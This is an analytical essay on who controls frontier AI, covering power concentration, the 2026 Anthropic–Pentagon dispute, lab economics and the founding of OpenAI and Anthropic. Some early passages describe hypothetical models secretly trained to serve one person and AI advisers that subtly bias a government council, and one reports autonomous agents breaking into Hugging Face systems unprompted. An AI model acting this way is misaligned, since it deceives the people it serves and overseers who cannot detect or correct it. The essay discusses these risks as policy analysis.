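The argument for giving control to careful developers assumes that others can identify them. A leader who wants power has every reason to sound cautious while other people can still refuse it, so the real test of that caution comes only once they can't. 80,000 Hours thinks it quite likely that people willing to seize power would have other bad traits. It also describes how a company might secretly train its models to serve one person while the models appeared to behave normally, which outsiders with weaker AI might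 never discover.

Some critics compare a single successful AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enormous power and corrupts even those who mean to use it well. The comparison holds even if nothing about the technology is evil, since people behave decently partly because they need one another's help and approval, and someone with overwhelming power would need neither. The project would also attract people who wanted to take it over.

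Part of this objection also applies to a holder who remains well-intentioned, because everyone else would still depend on the project's goodwill, much as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. An international coalition would be better than one company, but it would still need the consent of ordinary citizens and might have little time to get it. Two or three projects could check one another unless they colluded. A single project could also license its models to many companies, but it could withdraw the licences.

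Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, explains why whoever held such control might be impossible to remove. Rulers have always depended on large numbers of soldiers and police to enforce their orders, officials to run the state, and workers to pay taxes. Each group can refuse, which gives the public some bargaining power even under a bad government. If machines did the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres produced the revenue, a ruler could ignore all of them. Ball points out that elections might continue after voters had lost any real say.

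Being able to correct whoever holds power matters even if they are kind, because kind people make mistakes. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. In the past, dictators died, rival states stayed outside their control, and workers could strike. A government run by AI might preserve its founder's values indefinitely, and with no rivals and no need for workers, it would face none of these pressures to change.

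Formal oversight might not help much. 80,000 Hours imagines the American government merging the country's AI projects under a council of nine. Apex, the leading company, gets only three seats, but it supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. Its models draft most of the proposals and assess the options, with a slight bias that nobody else's AI is good enough to detect. Within a few years, without outvoting anyone, the company's executives are steering the council's major decisions.

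Defenders of concentration can reply that spreading control also risks catastrophe. Ball himself rejects "the most radical decentralization of power imaginable". He thinks a world in which any malicious person could easily harm millions would not have the right balance of power. He adds that some dangers don't start with malicious people. During 2026, autonomous AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without instructions to do so. He wants a balance in which no actor, or small group of actors, can dominate the rest.

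A second reply is that although a dominant developer's mistake might be permanent, human extinction would be too, and the chance to correct errors only helps people who survive the first one. 80,000 Hours answers that nobody has to choose between a benevolent dictatorship and disaster. Regulation, international agreements and better safety techniques could reduce both risks, and audits that check a model for hidden aims would guard against a power-hungry executive as well as a rogue AI. It also warns that the prospect of a single winner would make the race more desperate, and concludes that the overall effect of concentration on the other risks is unclear.

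The disagreement is over whether concentrating control removes more risk than it adds. Suppose, for illustration, that five laboratories each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96^5, or about 18%. Merging them into one equally careful laboratory reduces the chance of an accident to 4%, but the merged laboratory might abuse its power or make a mistake that nobody can reverse. If the chance of that is more than about 15%, the merger makes the world more dangerous.

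The acceptable risk of abuse would be higher than 15% if competition makes all five developers hurry, because merging them would then reduce the risk of failure more, and lower if all five use the same methods and would fail for the same reasons. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate how likely an unopposed developer is to abuse its power, and people's estimates tend to depend on whom they imagine in charge.

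### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense

Early in 2026, Anthropic and the American government came into conflict over which uses of AI were safe. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts both sides accept. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see directly how the department used the model.

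In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

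At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department. He gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would bar it from government work and declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might compromise national security. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and said he would never let the company dictate how the military fights.

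Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. It found that the department was free to choose another supplier but had no real basis to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

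In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation made under a broader law, saying that judges should be slow to manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply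 Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

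On one reading, Anthropic is a careful company that kept its word at its own expense. It says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. A company interested only in money would probably have signed. By refusing, Anthropic also acted as a private check on a government that wanted fewer limits on surveillance. If Ball is right, such checks will matter more as rulers need fewer people.

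In the government's view, an unelected company tried to keep a say in military decisions that belong to elected leaders. An army can't safely depend on a supplier whose product might refuse an order during a war. This is less convincing as an explanation of why the government blacklisted Anthropic, because the court in California found that officials wanted to make an example of the company. But that finding leaves open who should make such decisions. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and claimed only the right to withhold his product from two uses.

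That right was modest because the department could get AI for autonomous weapons from other suppliers if Anthropic withheld Claude. If Anthropic had been the only frontier laboratory, its refusal would have kept the government from using frontier AI in these weapons, and the government would have had a much stronger reason to take the company over. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows how a takeover might have begun. Anyone who wants a single careful developer therefore has to explain how it would stay in careful hands once its own government wanted control of it. A national project would put that government in charge from the start.

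## The view that money, computing power and ambition explain concentration

Sceptics of the two previous views think a few companies would control advanced AI even if nobody had ever worried about catastrophe. Frontier models cost so much that few organisations can build them, and the people who run those organisations want to stay in charge, as founders of big companies usually do. On this account, leaders talk about safety mainly because it helps them with investors, recruits and governments.

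### Why so few companies can build frontier models

A developer has to pay for research, chips and training before it sells anything. After that, it pays for computing each time a customer uses the model, but it doesn't have to pay for the research and training again. A company with many customers can therefore spread those upfront costs across more sales.

Suppose two laboratories each spend $10 billion developing equally good models, and each unit of work costs $1 to run. One sells 10 billion units and the other 2 billion. Including development, each unit costs the larger laboratory $2 and the smaller one $6. At a price of $3, the larger laboratory earns a $10 billion profit, enough to pay for another model, while the smaller one loses $6 billion.

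The same arithmetic limits how many laboratories can survive. Suppose customers spend *R* dollars a year on frontier models, the laboratories keep a fraction *m* of that after paying to run the models, and each must spend *F* dollars a year developing its next model. Then at most *mR*/*F* laboratories can cover their costs. If *R* is $200 billion, *m* is one half and *F* is $25 billion, the limit is four, and it does not depend on what the laboratories' leaders believe about catastrophe.

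A growing market often doesn't make room for more firms. The economist John Sutton explained why in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). Where firms compete by spending on quality, a bigger market leads each of them to spend more, so *F* rises along with *R*.

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77% from the year before, according to a count in Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, ranked Colossus 2, which Musk's xAI built, as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Even companies this large seek outside money. Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX had arranged a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers, according to *Anthropic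 IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

Anthropic shows how revenue comes to pay for the next model. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent twice its revenue on computing. A year later, its computing bill had almost quadrupled to $8.95 billion but came to 55% of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. To match that spending, a newcomer would have to raise nearly all of the money from investors.

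Money alone may not be enough, because advanced chips are scarce and companies book them years ahead. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also rents computing power from SpaceX, which owns its competitor xAI, and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready. Fried (2026) notes in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that either side can cancel that deal with 90 days' notice. So Musk could take away a large part of a rival's computing power within three months.

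Fried put Anthropic's total computing commitments at $637 billion, more than nine years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The contracts include minimum payments, but many customers pay by usage and can leave when they like. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its investors, suppliers and competitors. These commitments and dependencies limit what the company's leaders can do, however sincere they are. If they stopped releasing models for two years out of caution, the company would still owe the minimum payments.

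A laboratory can also use its best model to develop the next one. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that its staff's monthly use of Claude had been worth more than their pay, excluding stock, since April 2026. Anthropic valued this usage at the prices it charges customers, so the comparison doesn't mean that Claude costs the company more than its employees do. The value rose more than 250-fold between January and September, and by September Claude was writing over 90% of the contributions to the company's code. Anthropic told investors that these gains compound, "further strengthening our leadership position".

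In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to build AI that builds AI. According to him, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If he is right, ordinary competition is enough to push a company towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also warned investors that its models might advance faster than its ability to make them safe.

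High costs don't keep everyone else out, however. A company that can't afford to develop a leading model may still be able to stay close behind through distillation, which means putting a huge number of questions to a rival's model and training its own on the answers. Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules, and Fried reports that some outside experts suspect much of this came from distillation.

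Costs also explain the number of frontier laboratories much better than they explain who runs each one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners". A single share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes but no right to profits. If money alone bought control, the partners would have the votes. Sceptics look to ambition to explain why the founders have control instead.

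### What companies gain from warnings

In September 2026 the Associated Press examined what Anthropic and OpenAI stood to gain by warning that their own technology could endanger humanity. The Los Angeles Times published the report as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the American midterm elections were weeks away.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the calls for caution were meant to please investors before the listings and to prepare for a change in the political mood. He argued that the biggest laboratories, by presenting themselves as the safest bet, could attract money and chip deals that would otherwise go to smaller competitors. "They're creating a wall or a moat within this sector," he said, and he expected them to cite safety as the reason.

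Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the American government's AI testing centre, noted that the companies were offering to write their own auditing terms and choose their own auditors, rather than asking for more oversight from the centre. Stosz now works for an organisation that tests AI models, so he has a professional interest in how auditing develops. But his observation bears directly on control, because the companies wanted checks whose terms they would set. Whether such rules lead to regulatory capture is a separate question.

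Two former OpenAI employees criticised the companies for different reasons. Sarah Shoker, who led its geopolitics team, objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024 because he feared a catastrophe, thinks the danger is real and that the companies are using up the political will to address it. Someone can therefore believe the warnings and still think the companies issue them out of self-interest.

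An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Both replies are partly persuasive. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He can't have written that to promote a share sale eleven years later. But a leader who first gave a warning sincerely may later repeat it both because they believe it and because it has become useful.

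It's also unclear how much investors welcome warnings of catastrophe. Shares in AI companies fell sharply after Amodei called for slower progress on 12 September, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic less because it has a legal duty to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' interests. The company admitted in a draft prospectus that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, though it also said "the market will reward" safe AI, according to Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*.

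Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. That would be a strange choice if Anthropic believed that fear sold shares. The more than 90 pages of risks are little evidence either way, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic did suggest in the filing that it was the company best placed to handle the danger. It probably benefits more from a reputation for trustworthiness than from fear, especially with large businesses deciding whose AI to let into their systems.

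That reputation also helps with hiring. Few researchers can build frontier models, and many of those who worry about AI would rather work for leaders who share their worry. The sceptical account therefore still relies on fear of AI to explain part of a company's growth. Even if a leader only pretended to be afraid, the researchers' real fear would have drawn them to the company and helped it grow.

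The companies' actions after their warnings are better evidence than the warnings themselves. A week after Amodei's call, Anthropic was considering a new model to counter the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to three people quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). It released Claude Opus 5.5 three days later. Anthropic explained that it wanted a slowdown for models that could fully automate AI research, not for today's models. The explanation is coherent, but it left the slowdown for the future and allowed Anthropic to keep selling its current product.

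Anthropic has told investors that new models drive its revenue and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to compete, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. During a sample week in July, it used 6% of its research computing for safety. That is a small share for a company founded to make AI safe, though it isn't a full measure of the company's effort because some safety work needs little computing.

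There is also evidence against this view. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new frontier model by more than a month to improve security, and warned that such pauses could cost it revenue and leave it behind competitors. But the delay was meant to prevent the theft of model weights and trade secrets, which a company unconcerned about catastrophe would also want to protect.

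Anthropic's later pause in releasing new models is harder to explain by profit. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company raised a record $81.3 billion in its listing. On the day trading began, Amodei promised, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Eleven days later he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This is a real sacrifice for a company that depends on new releases. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic had already raised the money, and that a laboratory can keep using a model for its own research without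 selling it. How long the pause lasts, and whether Anthropic's staff keep using newer models during it, will help show how much the company gave up.

### Who controls laboratories without a founding safety mission

If fear of catastrophe were necessary for concentrated control, companies whose founders never shared it should be less tightly held. They aren't. Meta and Alphabet each have a class of shares with ten votes apiece, which their founders kept when they sold ordinary shares to the public. If a founder holds a fraction *f* of the company in such shares and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder's part of the votes is:

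10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*)

Anyone with more than one-eleventh of the shares therefore has a majority. Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta, so this formula gives him 60% of the votes, which is very close to the real figure.

| Company | Who has control | Extent of control |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% of votes in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Together, just over half of votes in 2025 |
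| SpaceX, now including xAI | Elon Musk | About 79% of votes before the merger |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | About 84% of the company in early 2025 |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders and a trust | Founders have 50.1% of general votes; the trust elects most directors |

At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, the founders secured their voting power long before AI became the main business. Page and Brin set up their voting arrangement for Google's 2004 listing, telling investors that it would protect the company's long-term goals from outside pressure. Zuckerberg did the same in 2012, in a letter that described Facebook as a social mission. Anthropic's founders followed this Silicon Valley custom, which is unrelated to extinction risk, when they justified their votes by calling themselves good stewards of a mission.

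Formal control is less concentrated within the laboratories founded on safety than within Meta, where Zuckerberg alone can choose the entire board. Anthropic has its trust, and OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board of its for-profit company.

Musk is hard to place on either side of the comparison. He has warned about AI for over a decade, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months. He incorporated xAI the same month. His stated fear of AI may explain why he founded xAI, but it can't explain his voting power at SpaceX, which he started in 2002 with the aim of settling Mars.

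The Chinese laboratories are further from the American debate. Liang built DeepSeek with the profits of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and says he is driven mainly by curiosity about intelligence. In a 2024 interview he said that money had never been a problem for the company, but that the American ban on selling advanced chips to China was. He controls the laboratory because he paid for it himself. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, took the more common route of relying on a large technology company. By March 2024 Alibaba had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot. The Chinese government has authority over both companies, since developers must register AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public.

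However, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their main models. Liang can decide what DeepSeek trains, but once the weights are out he can't decide who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, and give safety as one of the reasons. Fear may therefore have more effect on who can use AI than on who runs the laboratory. But fear isn't necessary for keeping weights private, because Google does the same with its best models, and any company that sells access has a commercial reason to do so.

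### Where fear could still make a difference

Concentration can happen without fear of AI, but fear can still have caused it in particular cases, just as smoking causes many cases of lung cancer even though people who never smoked also get it. Zuckerberg's voting power shows that a founder can get control of an AI laboratory without being afraid of AI. But we can't infer from this whether Anthropic would exist if its founders had been unafraid, or whether its investors and staff would have accepted the founders' special share without the safety argument.

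The companies in the comparison also reacted to one another. Google merged its two main AI groups in April 2023, five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and Meta greatly increased its spending in the years that followed. If safety-motivated people started the race, as Ngo believes, some of these reactions may be an indirect result of their fear. The sceptics reply that the technology was so promising that somebody would have started the race anyway, probably Google, whose researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017.

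Fear of AI's risks probably affected funding most when laboratories were still cheap. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded research on AI risk, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in 2021. The next year Sam Bankman-Fried, who had also given money to reduce AI risks, invested about $500 million through his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX later collapsed, and a court convicted him of fraud. Today $124 million would cover little more than one day of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX, but in 2021 it helped a group of worried researchers start their own frontier laboratory.

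## How distrust of a rival shaped the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind in London in 2010, hoped that AGI would have only one serious developer. Hassabis thought that a "singleton" gave the best chance of safe AI, according to passages quoted in *Book review* from *The Infinity Machine* (2026), the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's book about the company. He imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to work only on building a safe superintelligence. Mallaby writes that the idea came up in conversation from time to time, so it was probably more a hope than a worked-out plan.

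If the race model is right, the hope for a single project was sensible, because a lone team has no rival to beat. But that works only if everyone who could start a second project trusts the first. Hassabis was in effect asking other ambitious people, some of them as worried about AI as he was, to leave the technology to him.

### How Musk went from DeepMind's investor to its rival

Elon Musk was an early investor in DeepMind. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby recounted a conversation between Musk and Hassabis. Musk said his own project was the most important in the world, since people could escape to Mars if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that his AI could build its own rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said he thought he wanted to do AI too.

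In early 2014 Musk tried to buy DeepMind, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity. Hassabis pointed out that Musk had no serious computing power, and sold the company to Google for £400 million. Musk distrusted Google. Its co-founder Larry Page had told him that it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing people, and Musk reacted badly. He also turned against Hassabis and called him an evil genius, citing a computer game called *Evil Genius* that Hassabis had once worked on.

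DeepMind's safety board held its only meeting in August 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's company SpaceX. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, listened to DeepMind's plans, and four months later both were backing OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis had invited them in good faith and that they used what they heard to "double-cross him".

The plan for a rival laboratory was about three months old when the board met, so the meeting can't have been its origin. Emails released in Musk's lawsuit show that Altman wrote to him on 25 May 2015, saying that nobody could stop AI and that someone other than Google should get there first. A month later Musk agreed to Altman's proposal for a laboratory with five governors. The meeting may have made Musk more determined, or he may have learned there what he had to match. Hassabis still had good reason to be angry, since Musk sat through a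 confidential briefing while preparing to compete.

Mallaby's account is also closer to Hassabis than to the people Hassabis accuses. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and spoke to about a hundred others, but never to Altman. He thinks Musk wanted to be the dominant industrialist of the century and, once he couldn't build AI himself, wanted nobody to build it. But Musk then paid for another laboratory, which is hard to reconcile with that second judgment.

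Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations that every early laboratory began with people saying they mustn't destroy humanity. If so, fear of AI can't by itself explain why OpenAI's founders didn't join DeepMind. They must also have believed that Google, Page or Hassabis was the wrong owner. Anthropic later defended its own work with much the same argument Altman made in May 2015.

At first the founders planned some limits on themselves. In November 2015 Altman proposed a non-profit whose board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk, Altman and Sutskever would sit on the board and choose two outsiders to join them. Musk thought an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it would probably work better.

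He still feared DeepMind after the launch. In February 2016 he wrote to his co-founders that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He said it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, and wanted to give OpenAI "a high sense of urgency". The email is good evidence that his fear was real, because he had little reason to pretend to people who already worked with him. However, a businessman who merely hated losing might have written the same thing.

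### What Musk asked for in 2017

The dispute over control of OpenAI began with the cost of computing. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that AGI might take up to $10 billion of hardware. He also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras, which would have let OpenAI set the conditions under which AGI was created. Sutskever sought this lead for OpenAI two months before he objected to giving one man control of it.

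A charity was unlikely to raise billions, so the founders agreed to create a for-profit company. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event", and the founders spent the next six weeks negotiating over who would own and run the company.

According to OpenAI, Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board, and to be chief executive. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between him and the other founders, reported that he seemed unwilling to take less than 50 to 60% of the equity. OpenAI also says he explained on a call that he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. If true, he had a reason for wanting the shares that was unrelated to AI safety, but the claim rests on one side's memory of a conversation.

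Musk proposed a board on which his investors would appoint four directors, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three seats. He expected the board to grow to about 12 people, or 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world".

| Size of board | Directors Musk could appoint | Musk's share of votes | The other three founders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57% | 43% |
| 12 | 4 | 33% | 25% |
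| 16 | 4 | 25% | 19% |

Musk does not seem to have been planning a dictatorship. He called 25% the least influence he would be comfortable with, and added that if everyone else on the board opposed the founders, "we should probably lose."

But Musk's proposal also said that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors, including two of his co-founders, could keep a newcomer out. His four appointees could have blocked every addition and kept their majority for as long as they liked, and his co-founders couldn't have enforced his promise that his control would fade quickly. He may not have noticed this, since he wrote late at night and said that he was "super tired".

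On 15 September, Musk's wealth manager registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, which OpenAI describes as the planned for-profit. Five days later, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts".

They told Musk that his plan offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had assured them that he didn't want to control it, but the negotiation had convinced them that control mattered to him a great deal. He had said, for example, that he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while also saying that he hated being a chief executive. They reminded him of their common fear:

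> You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship.

They shared that concern, and they objected to giving anyone the option of becoming a dictator when a different structure could avoid it. They weren't saying that Musk was as bad as Hassabis.

In the email, Sutskever and Brockman also told Altman they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgments during the negotiation, because they didn't understand what he was trying to achieve. They didn't see why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and said his reasons for wanting it had changed. They asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and wanted to know how it related to his political goals. But they credited him with standing firm on long-term control of AGI when they had been ready to ignore the question.

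Sutskever and Brockman's fear that Musk could become a dictator was probably sincere, though it wasn't their only motive. They raised it after weeks of talk about shares, which can make it look like a bargaining move. They admitted that the prospect of money in two or three years had kept them from pressing the point earlier, because they thought their equity was good enough. But they also offered to give up their equity and personal control and to make themselves "easily firable" if Musk would keep working with them. People who only wanted a better deal wouldn't normally offer that. Brockman's diary shows that he also had other reasons for wanting to get away from Musk.

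Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough," and told them either to start something of their own or to continue OpenAI as a non-profit. He said he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" That is the only reply from him that OpenAI published, and it doesn't address their questions.

In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He proposed moving it into his car company, Tesla, where it would have had an immediate budget of a billion dollars, according to OpenAI. The staff didn't want to work for Tesla. Musk also complained that people would credit him with more influence than he had. He left in February and said he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla.

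Brockman's answer to the January email mixes principle and strategy more clearly than any other message in the collection. He wrote that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI wouldn't destroy the world in a close race. In the same message he called the moral high ground "our biggest tool", and said OpenAI could keep it by trying to stay a non-profit and putting more work into safety. It seems more likely that Brockman believed in the mission and knew it was useful than that safety was just a recruiting pitch, as a sceptic could argue from this email, since he was writing privately to a man who had told him more than once that a non-profit might not be the right structure.

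OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019, controlled by the non-profit and with a cap on investors' returns. Altman became its chief executive, a title both he and Musk had wanted. Musk had failed to get sole control, and nobody else got it in the form he had asked for.

### Musk's account and the trial

Musk says that he gave a charity $38 million to develop AI for everyone's benefit, and that Altman and Brockman betrayed him by turning it into a business that made them rich. "I gave them free funding to create a startup," he told the court (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

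He had used almost the same words in his angry reply of September 2017, which makes it hard to dismiss the complaint as something he thought up after founding a competitor. But in the weeks before that reply he had tried to get majority ownership of a for-profit version, so his objection then can't have been to profit as such. He could still fairly object to others profiting from a charity that he had funded and they controlled.

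OpenAI says Musk wanted to run the company, left when he couldn't, and sued once he had a rival business to promote. Each side accused the other of hiding an ordinary motive behind a noble one. The two accounts are compatible, since Musk may have wanted control in 2017 and OpenAI may later have moved away from what its donors thought they were paying for.

The three-week trial in Oakland, California, added hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and notes. Gold and Delouya list several things that bear on distrust:

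- Overtaking Google, which people then considered the leader in AI, was a large part of why the founders created OpenAI.
- After Musk left, Zilis passed him information about OpenAI. She had been one of its directors and is the mother of four of his children.
- Musk and Mark Zuckerberg exchanged texts about possibly buying OpenAI together.

These texts are the hardest to reconcile with Musk's stated fear of one person controlling AI. They probably relate to his $97.3 billion offer for OpenAI in February 2025, which OpenAI called a "sham bid" intended to disrupt its fundraising. A judge let OpenAI sue him over it, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI remained a charity, so he may have meant it partly as pressure. But if it had succeeded, Musk, who already owned one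 frontier laboratory, would have taken over another, possibly with the help of the owner of a third.

None of the new papers settled who was right. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) observed after two weeks of testimony that there had been no "smoking-gun document". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that the case depended on whom the jurors believed.

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He argued that he understood what had happened to OpenAI only in 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.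 The jury found that he had known enough by 2021.

Musk called the ruling a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, Gonzalez Rogers appointed a judge from Alabama to mediate Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and all other claims without a final judgment (MLex, 2026). Musk's company xAI announced an appeal that month in a separate lawsuit. That suit accuses OpenAI of hiring xAI employees to get trade secrets, and a different judge has dismissed it twice (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026).

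The lawsuit provides useful but incomplete evidence of people's motives. The court could make both sides hand over papers that neither would have given a journalist, including some that embarrass the people who wrote them. But OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and blacked out parts of several. We can be confident that Musk wrote the published sentences, but not that they are typical of what he wrote or that the blacked-out lines wouldn't change their meaning. The most important parts of the negotiation also took place on calls that nobody recorded.

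A missing email could not change the fact that Musk made a written proposal for the board and his co-founders refused it, but it could easily change our view of why Altman wanted to be chief executive. Musk would have had every reason to publish anything damning about Altman's motives, although Altman may have explained them only in person.

### Why the Amodeis left OpenAI

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving with several colleagues. OpenAI expected their new project to focus more on research and less on products. The group founded Anthropic in early 2021, with Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president.

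Amodei has explained the split in several ways. He told Fortune in 2023 that his group at OpenAI believed models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, but that greater size wouldn't make them safe without separate work on safety. This explains why they wanted to do safety research, but not why they left OpenAI, where they were already doing it.

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei came closer to explaining why the group left OpenAI. He denied that the reason was OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or an objection to selling AI; he had helped build GPT-3, the model OpenAI was selling. He said that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to take people you trust and pursue your own. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that a company's leaders must be trustworthy and sincere, and that working for someone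 who isn't honest means contributing to something bad.

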